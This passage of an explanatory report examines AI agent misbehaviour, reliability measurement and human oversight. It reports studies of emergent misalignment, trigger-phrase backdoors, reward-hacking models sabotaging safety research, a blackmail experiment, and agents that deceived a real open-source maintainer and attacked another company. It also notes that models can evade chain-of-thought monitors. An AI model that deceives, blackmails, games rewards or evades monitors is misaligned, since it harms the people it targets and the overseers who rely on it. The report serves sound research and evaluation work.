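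The retrained model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and about 6 per cent of the time on a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers on the selected questions. Another copy was trained on examples with the same flawed code, but in these the users had requested flawed code for a computer security class. That copy showed no comparable change. The flawed code alone was apparently not enough to cause the change, and it mattered that the assistant seemed to be deceiving its users.

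Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The model then gave malicious answers to the unrelated questions when they included the phrase and behaved normally when they didn't. A deployer could have tested that model thoroughly, found nothing wrong, and put it into a setting where the phrase occurred, so choosing the setting carefully gives little protection against a tendency nobody knows about.

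This result calls for some caution because the researchers trained the model on a concentrated set of bad examples and mostly measured what it said in conversation rather than what it did as an agent. Later work at OpenAI also found that a few hundred good examples could largely undo the damage. Ordinary training can have a similar effect, though. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports that a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training went on to sabotage safety research in other tests. Telling the model during training that this cheating was acceptable largely prevented it from leading to other misbehaviour, although the model kept cheating. These results make it more plausible that the shortcuts OpenAI rewarded in training affected its agents' behaviour in July, but they don't establish it.

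### Contrived scenes and talk of intent

AISI's own researchers have sharply criticised such experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on "scheming" by AI systems with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that much of Nim's signing imitated his trainers.

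Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming. They argue that researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack proper control conditions and a clear theory of what they are looking for, and assume what they ought to prove when they use words such as "pretend" or "want". They also object to scenarios so contrived that it is unclear what a model's behaviour in them means.

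The blackmail experiment is open to much of this criticism. The executive's affair turns up just before he is due to shut the model down, and the model has few other ways to stop him. A language model trained on a great deal of fiction might continue the story in the obvious way. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenes were artificial and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Researchers measured the 96 per cent rate in a situation they had built to make blackmail likely, so it does not show how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real office. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* mentions the related criticism that researchers find worrying behaviour because they search for it.

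This objection applies less to comparisons than to single rates. If two models face the same contrived scene and one misbehaves five times as often, the scene alone cannot explain the difference. The contrivance could still distort the result if only one model recognised the test. The blackmail study also had control conditions, including the version of the leak scene with no pressure on the model.

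Researchers have tried to address the criticism by improving their methods. Järviniemi and colleagues took precautions against circular analysis, in which people test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. AISI has built a tool that imitates real deployments, to make it harder for models to detect that they are in a test.

The July runs are a more direct answer to the charge of contrivance, because the software project and its maintainer were real. They do not settle whether the agents intended to deceive. AISI writes of "goal-directed deception" but says it cannot be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Summerfield and colleagues' warning applies, since a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that Mythos 5 knew it was deceiving a real person. But the maintainer faced invented colleagues and malicious code whatever the model believed.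 An experimenter can count such actions without deciding whether the agent meant them, and that count is enough for the predictability view. The threat view requires evidence of aims that outlast the task, but AISI says the agent acted as it did to complete its assigned task.

### A model that is safer in one setting and worse in another

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra generally behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra is significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports that over 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 flags for Astra at severity level 3 or higher, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These levels are for behaviour that a reasonable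 user would strongly object to.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks: flags at level 3 or above | 73 | 34 |
| AISI's simulated security test: runs with a completed attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The tests differ in almost every respect, including who ran them, which safeguards were on and what counted as misbehaviour, so both results could be correct. Astra may be more careful in ordinary work and more dangerous when somebody asks it to hack and switches off the filters. Its behaviour may also have been uneven within OpenAI's simulation, where it had fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials.

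If each model had a fixed level of risk a(m), and each setting multiplied it by a fixed amount b(c), then

r(m, c) = a(m) × b(c)

and the safer of two models would be safer in every setting. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol do not seem to fit this formula. A deployer therefore cannot take the improvement that a developer measured in one setting and assume it will hold in her own. Nor can she assume that a prompt and harness that made one model 100 times safer will do as much for the next one.

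OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their chain of thought. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the models to try, so it does not show that the models would do so unprompted. Still, a monitor that worked well on an older model may work less well on a newer one.

OpenAI's 100-fold result suggests that changing the setting is often the quickest way to reduce harm, as the deployment view holds. Because models differ, someone has to check the setting again whenever the model changes, as the predictability view requires. AISI had long given agents open internet access in tests like those of July, and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It now says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable.

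## Measurements of how consistently agents behave

A deployer judging a new model usually starts with its benchmark score, the share of a standard set of tasks that it completes. Agents with the same score can suit very different uses. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80 per cent of their tasks. The first fails by putting a file in the wrong subfolder, while the second has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. The score also doesn't show whether an agent that completed a task today would complete it again tomorrow.

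### When every attempt has to succeed

If an agent handles each refund request correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it handles k requests in a row correctly is pᵏ. When p is 90 per cent, the chance of handling eight in a row correctly is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

Researchers call this figure, the chance that all k attempts succeed, pass^k. They also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the same agent and eight attempts, pass@k is almost exactly 100 per cent. Pass@k is more useful to a programmer who can check every attempt with a good test and keep one that works. An airline whose agent pays out refunds needs pass^k, because every attempt affects a customer.

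Real tasks rarely share one success rate. If task i has success rate pᵢ and there are N tasks, the chance of succeeding k times at the same task, averaged over tasks, is

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢᵏ

Three imaginary agents that all average 90 per cent come out very differently:

| Agent | One attempt | All of eight attempts at the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time at every task | 90% | 43% |
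| Always solves 8 tasks in 10, and solves the other 2 half the time | 90% | 80% |
| Always solves 9 tasks in 10 and never solves the tenth | 90% | 90% |

If attempts are independent, 43 per cent is the lowest possible figure for an agent with this average. Any unevenness between tasks raises it.

An agent's success rate can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved each task in the last group half the time, its average success rate would be 50 per cent, and its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts at a randomly chosen task would be about 33 per cent. Calculating that chance from the average alone would give 0.5⁸, or 0.4 per cent. METR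 normally runs each task six times, so some tasks that GPT-5 "always" solved may be ones it would sometimes fail. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success would pass all six runs about half the time.

Uneven performance across tasks helps a deployer only if she can tell which tasks the agent is likely to fail. If eight different tasks are drawn at random from a large pool, each of the three agents in the table has a 43 per cent chance of getting all eight right. But the owner of the third agent can look for the tasks it never solves and give them to somebody else, while the first agent has no such tasks to exclude.

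### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA is a set of 165 problems for a general assistant that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

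| Dimension | What it means | How they tested it | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Behaving the same way under identical conditions | Five runs of each task | Little better |
| Robustness | Coping with small changes in conditions | Reworded instructions, faulty tools, changed data formats | Most models coped with faults and formats; many still stumbled over rewording |
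| Predictability | Recognising when it is likely to fail | Asking the agent to rate its confidence after each task | Confidence closer to actual success rates, but mixed results at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | Breaking few rules, and doing little harm when it does | A language model looked for violations in the records | Clearly fewer violations |

To measure consistency of outcome, they gave each task a score of

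(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. This separates consistency from ability, so an agent can score well by failing dependably.

The runs varied even though Rabanser and colleagues turned off random token selection by setting the temperature to zero on every model that allowed it. Computers round numbers when they calculate, and the rounding can vary with how many other requests a server is processing. The difference is sometimes enough to change a token. A deployer therefore cannot make an agent repeatable just by setting the temperature to zero.

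Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

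How bad these results look depends on what "overall reliability" includes. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but omits safety because an average would hide rare disasters. That reason is sensible, but newer models improved most clearly on safety, so someone who worries mainly about unauthorised actions could find the same results fairly encouraging. However, a language model produced the safety ratings, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The study also used only two benchmarks, with a single harness for each.

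Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability ensures consistency only for an agent that never fails. They are responding to the objection that reliability will improve without separate work as models become more capable. Current agents are well short of never failing, and researchers keep writing harder tests as the old ones become easy.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the leading defenders of the deployment view, co-wrote the paper with colleagues. They ask developers to design and train agents for reliability as well as capability. They suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed trial to real work. They also want stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, but would be unacceptable working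 alone.

This covers much of what the predictability view requires. It is compatible with their other work, because people would still decide what to permit, using the measurements. But it rules out any version of the deployment view in which a careful deployer can ignore how the model behaves. The paper also warns that a perfectly consistent agent could be pursuing the wrong goal, and that companies might use good reliability scores to justify deploying too early.

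### METR's time horizons

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. An agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80 per cent. The horizon measures difficulty in human working time, not how long an agent can be left alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

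One can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, for illustration, that h is eight hours and β is 1. The agent's 80 per cent horizon is then a quarter of h, or two hours. Its 99 per cent horizon is h/99, or about five minutes. "An agent that can do a day's work" and "an agent that can be trusted with five minutes' work" could describe the same system.

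METR has not reported a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow at similar rates to one another, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have done so. If they do, the 99 per cent horizon of the imaginary agent's successors would reach eight hours after about 6.6 doublings.

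*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the horizon measure. It put the 50 per cent horizon of leading models at around 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. METR extended its tests in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, 6.6 doublings would take about two years.

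These figures are most informative about well-defined work that a computer can mark. METR notes that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result rather than whether it passes automatic checks. Its contractors also start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours and might take an experienced colleague much less. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the change and said he was not surprised that models fell short.

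*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its staff use agents. Naam finds that the length of real internal tasks that agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Staff may give agents harder or vaguer work as the agents improve, which would hold this figure down. Either way, deployers cannot use METR's chart to determine their own agents' success rates.

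A time horizon does not measure the risk of harm, because a run that ends with unfinished code and one that ends with a deleted database count equally as failures.

### Random errors and systematic ones

An unreliable agent might do the same wrong thing every time or something different on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common. Their work, which came out of an Anthropic research fellowship, uses a standard division of error from statistics:

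error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if all the error is systematic and 1 if all of it is random.

If a model passes a test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. Error-incoherence over many tasks is the total variance divided by the total error. The three imaginary agents with a 90 per cent average have error-incoherence of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 respectively, although they all fail equally often. Hägele and colleagues scored coding tasks in much this way, test by test, and used a related formula for multiple-choice questions.

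The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually sampling each at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median had more random errors than shorter runs, with nearly the same accuracy. This comparison does not settle the cause either, because on some questions a long argument may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one can. The effect would then come from the questions rather than the models.

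Among the Qwen3 models, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed level or rose as model size increased, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures of advanced AI on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Small deviations accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them. One correction is to average several answers, which cuts the variance in proportion to the number of answers. This works for exam questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as an agent deleting a folder.

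On this evidence, the threat view's picture of a single-minded adversary fits the tested models poorly. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a different method. Eight models played a game in which the highest-scoring choice also brought a consequence, such as shutdown or closer oversight, at varying levels of severity. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and consequence showed a coherent trade-off between points and consequence. However, a one-digit choice in a made-up game is weak evidence about what an agent would do in a real network.

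Reward hacking is a more serious exception. Hägele and colleagues believe the scoring in their own tasks was essentially sound. But they worry that if developers train a model on a badly specified goal, systematic error would come to dominate as the model improves, and they conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned from training that rewarded shortcuts, so the paper's main result may not apply to them.

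*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the measure of incoherence is a ratio and does not show how large the errors are. A model with tiny errors would count as highly incoherent if those errors were random, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The objection is right about the arithmetic, since a model that passes a test 99 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99 on that test. The critique also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best and cannot support conclusions about systems far more capable than people.

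The researchers accepted part of this criticism. They revised their blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They also conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word for consistency between samples. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, still defends the measure. He argues that a model with small random errors would be much safer than one with systematic errors, because its unintended behaviour would not be consistent across copies or over time.

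That reassurance is limited because, as the researchers acknowledge, they did not measure consistency within a single run. An agent might settle on a different wrong plan each time and carry each one out competently. Its errors would count as random, but the victim of any one run would face a persistent attacker. In the July intrusion, only some agents joined in, but those that did were persistent enough to break into another company.

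### What testing can establish about rare failures

The most serious failures may be too rare to appear in a test at all. If an agent fails in a share r of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open at 95 per cent confidence, one sets this chance to 5 per cent and solves for r:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

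An agent that completes 3,000 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000 failures in a million runs. The true rate might be far lower, but 3,000 runs are too few to show that.

Safety engineers in other industries work to much stricter limits. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the most demanding level of one widely used industrial standard requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. Establishing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 runs without such a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing alone would take an impractical three billion hours to confirm this, so aviation engineers also analyse how each component can fail and how failures combine. Engineers can't analyse a model's behaviour part by part in the same way, so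 deployers depend more on testing.

Published tests of agents are small by comparison. Running the 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If a model had committed no serious violations in those runs, its true rate of serious violations could still have been 2.3 per cent.

Estimating an agent's failure rate from the number of runs assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a company reaches 3,000 runs by repeating 30 tasks 100 times each. If failure depends mostly on the task, the runs reveal little about how the agent would perform on other tasks. If failure depends entirely on the task, the company has in effect only 30 observations, and the failure rate across new tasks could be nearly 10 per cent even if no run failed. A company with a fixed testing budget should therefore usually spend more of it on different tasks than on repetition, once it has repeated tasks enough to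 see how much the agent varies.

The bound also applies only to use that resembles the test. Customers phrase requests in ways the testers did not anticipate, databases change format, and some models act differently when there are signs of a test. Testers largely have to restart the count after the model or system prompt changes.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent may be good enough for a deployer, depending on the harm each failure causes. A law firm can tolerate an agent that misfiles one letter in a thousand, provided somebody can find the letter, but a hospital could not accept losing patient records at the same rate. When testers observe no failures, the cautious way to calculate expected harm is to use the upper limit from the test as the failure rate instead of zero. If that risk is still too high, thousands more test runs may cost more than a barrier that works however the agent behaves,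 such as giving it access to a copy of the records instead of the originals.

She can also gather evidence by giving the agent only tasks that people can easily undo for its first few months. Each run is then another trial under real conditions, and a failure does little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect sensible institutions to adopt AI gradually in this way. The results are less useful for predicting what will happen when she widens the agent's permissions, because a clean record from an agent that can't delete files is poor evidence of how it will behave once it can.

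Another option is to let the agent handle the tasks it is confident about and send the rest to a person. This requires the agent to be less confident when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were generally better at distinguishing the tasks they got right from those they got wrong on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA's more open-ended ones, where some of the latest models were worse. This approach also depends on the person catching the agent's mistakes.

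## Studies of whether people can oversee AI systems

The deployment view relies on people being able to control what they deploy. They do this by choosing an agent's permissions, and by approving its actions or stopping it while it works. Researchers have mostly studied control while the agent is working, and most have found it weak.

### People who check a computer's advice

Governments used prediction software long before AI agents existed, and often promised that an official would check its output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, manuals, court rulings and guidance documents that call for such checks. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, 14 emphasize the official's freedom to disagree with it, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these requirements with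 research on human behavior and concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably meet them.

One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a computer and examine the evidence less closely. A person may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or may follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, police officers in London who checked the matches made by a live face-recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations of how the software reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

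American judges, by contrast, regularly override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score. Encouraging people to disagree with software therefore helps only if they disagree in the right cases. Green thinks this is a lot to ask, because agencies adopt the software on the grounds that it predicts better than their staff, then ask those staff to judge its predictions.

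Green cites some evidence that human oversight can catch errors. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by their screening tool. Some designs also help, such as asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the computer's. Green considers it an open question how much such measures could improve oversight.

The results may not carry over directly to agents. A reviewer can read an agent's command to delete a database, whereas a judge cannot check at the time of the decision whether a defendant will reoffend. But a reviewer, unlike a judge, may have to make a hundred decisions in an afternoon while doing other work.

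A British case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a human check has worked. After the BBC exposed organised cheating in an English test for visa applicants in 2014, the testing company used voice-recognition software to look for people who had sat the test for somebody else, and human reviewers checked the matches. According to the National Audit Office, the company classed about 58 per cent of the tests as invalid and about 39 per cent as questionable, a total of 97 per cent. A test could count as questionable because of irregularities at the test centre. The Home Office revoked visas based on the results.

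These totals do not show how often the reviewers disagreed with the software. Each recording they checked came with an accusation, and their verdicts alone cannot show how many of the people they failed were innocent. Finding that out would have required mixing in recordings already known to be genuine.

### Taking over at the last moment

Unlike reviewers, drivers of partly automated cars must watch a system that usually works and take over when it doesn't. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, examined crashes in which Teslas running the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit stationary emergency vehicles and similar obstacles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. At 30 metres per second, a car would cover most of the remaining distance before an alert driver began to brake.

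Drivers who were watching the road would have had more warning than this suggests. Where there was video, NHTSA estimated that the scene ahead would have been visible for about eight seconds. One can say that the drivers did not pay attention, although the manufacturer had told them to, and also that the design depended on constant attention while giving them little to do that would sustain it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about what is going on. Yet the operator is still expected to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle, which tend to be the hardest.

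### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh studied what it takes to supervise an agent by observing a team of biologists and computer scientists. The team was testing whether agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary laboratory work in a way scientists would accept. The team turned parts of its own work into repeatable tasks, ran agents on them and examined the results and records. Passi and Singh also interviewed people who build, use and study agents.

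They conclude that effective oversight has four components. People need *knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it fails, *observation* of what it is doing, *control* over what it may do, and timely *intervention* when something goes wrong. Intervention is useful only if people can tell when it is needed, but companies tend to concentrate on it because an approval prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

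The researchers found one agent's mistake only by reading afterwards how it had reached its result, because their automatic scoring had missed it. The agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The same shortcut could fail with a different group. If three flies moved at 6, 10 and 17 millimetres per second, measuring only the middle one would give 10, when the average is 11.

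Reading AI agents' messages takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to produce the names of two cities.

A well-chosen check can be much quicker. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls, and he could see at a glance if they did not. However, the plot can still look plausible when every label is attached to the wrong video frame, which can happen if an agent overlooks that some programming languages count from zero and others from one.

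Passi and Singh present this as an example of monitoring an agent in real time, but it is weak evidence about live supervision because the team did not watch its agents continuously. It does show that an expert can choose a signal worth watching, which a scrolling log of the agent's activity would not provide.

The team also tried steering agents in advance with either sparse instructions or detailed ones that included intermediate steps and advice about the data. In one small experiment, an agent did slightly worse with the sparse instructions, but the detailed ones cost more to run. Some of the researchers worried that detailed instructions were cheating, because the scientist would already have done the difficult thinking. A deployer who only wants a correct answer need not worry about this, but she must find an expert with time to write the instructions.

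Each practice helped to some extent but relied on someone who knew how flies walk or how to average their speeds. The evidence is a few cases from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh do not count how many errors each practice caught or missed. Readers who want rates have to turn to the companies that sell agents.

### Approving commands one at a time

Coding agents commonly ask permission before running a command. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested how well people handle these requests and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

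Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also ran the commands through *auto mode*, in which an automated classifier checks each action and the user sees far fewer requests. The classifier blocked 89 per cent. From the figures Anthropic gives, one can work out how the two kinds of check overlapped:

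| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, the two checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the 937 that auto mode stopped by itself. The testers rejected about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode caught but only about 5 per cent of those it missed. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on those six commands, but it does not support the hope that people will notice what the software misses.

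Anthropic published these figures about its own product to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and may have assumed that nothing in a paid study could do damage. Someone protecting her company's database would probably look more carefully. Anthropic also did not say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Still, a real user would have to be several times more attentive than the testers to be a reliable safeguard.

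In the earlier illustration of expected harm, monitoring caught 80 per cent of the ten failures that got past the access limits and missed two. A reviewer who performed like Anthropic's testers would miss between eight and nine of the ten.

Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a careful reviewer might also approve nearly everything. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which suggests that they think harder about plans. But they may reject a plan because it is not what they wanted, which takes a different skill from recognising danger.

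Data from real use are harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in what they were working on.

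In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), university researchers without a commercial interest in the results, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can miss harm from these actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

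Surveyed developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices reported approving actions without close review more often than those who knew of none. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests. The survey relied on self-reports from a sample that was not representative.

### How much freedom users give their agents

Users can also stop approval requests from appearing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the company's own records of Claude Code and of other agents built on its models. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

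The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it for around ten sessions. Anthropic infers that they had changed how they supervised the agent, letting it work while they watched for trouble. That is plausible, but their reasons for interrupting suggest that they were mostly concerned with finishing the task. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted something.

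Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models. It estimated that 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard and 73 per cent had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions from limited information, which did not cover safeguards elsewhere in a customer's system.

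Even if few actions are irreversible, most long tasks could include one. If each action independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have about a 55 per cent chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. This is only an illustration, because real actions are not independent and many agents never do anything irreversible. Anthropic also found that people were involved in 67 per cent of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest.

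By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had set rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined 177,436 publicly available tools that agents can connect to through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Some tools only read or analyse information, while others change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Tools that change something rose from 27 per cent of use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026.

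Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures do not measure how often agents called each tool. Most tools that change something are for tasks with moderate stakes, such as editing files, although tools for financial transactions have been growing fast. If the trend in downloads reflects real use, a request that a person approves without reading is more likely to change something now than it was two years ago.

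### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the damage can last longer than tiredness within a session, which might pass after a break. They argue that people who hand their work to an agent practise it less and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to recognise a mistake, and that newcomers may never acquire this knowledge.

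Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the problem worse. Developers commonly train models on users' approval. A tired overseer tends to approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training would produce more of them and make careless approval easier. This would be a form of reward hacking in which the human reviewer is the faulty measure. The idea is somewhat plausible because users' ratings probably helped to make OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter people. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and have no direct evidence that it has occurred with agents.

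Their claim about lasting loss of skill also goes beyond most of their evidence. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with help differs from supervising an agent, and reduced connectivity during the task would not establish a permanent loss of skill. Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on, which is consistent with fatigue, but nobody retested them months later. Older research on automation makes the concern reasonable, but the size of any lasting loss among people who supervise agents is unknown.

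Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a result to judge, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions while it carries out a plan. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before the agents change again. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that an overseer needs the energy and knowledge to use the logs and explanations.

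Mitchell and colleagues want developers and deployers to share the work of keeping overseers alert. An agent could ask a user to write down her own decision before it shows its recommendation. An employer could schedule breaks, move people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. It could also ensure that the people who approve an agent's output do not profit from approving it. Deployers could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Planting errors is the most informative of these proposals because it measures whether oversight works, but it also puts employees under surveillance.

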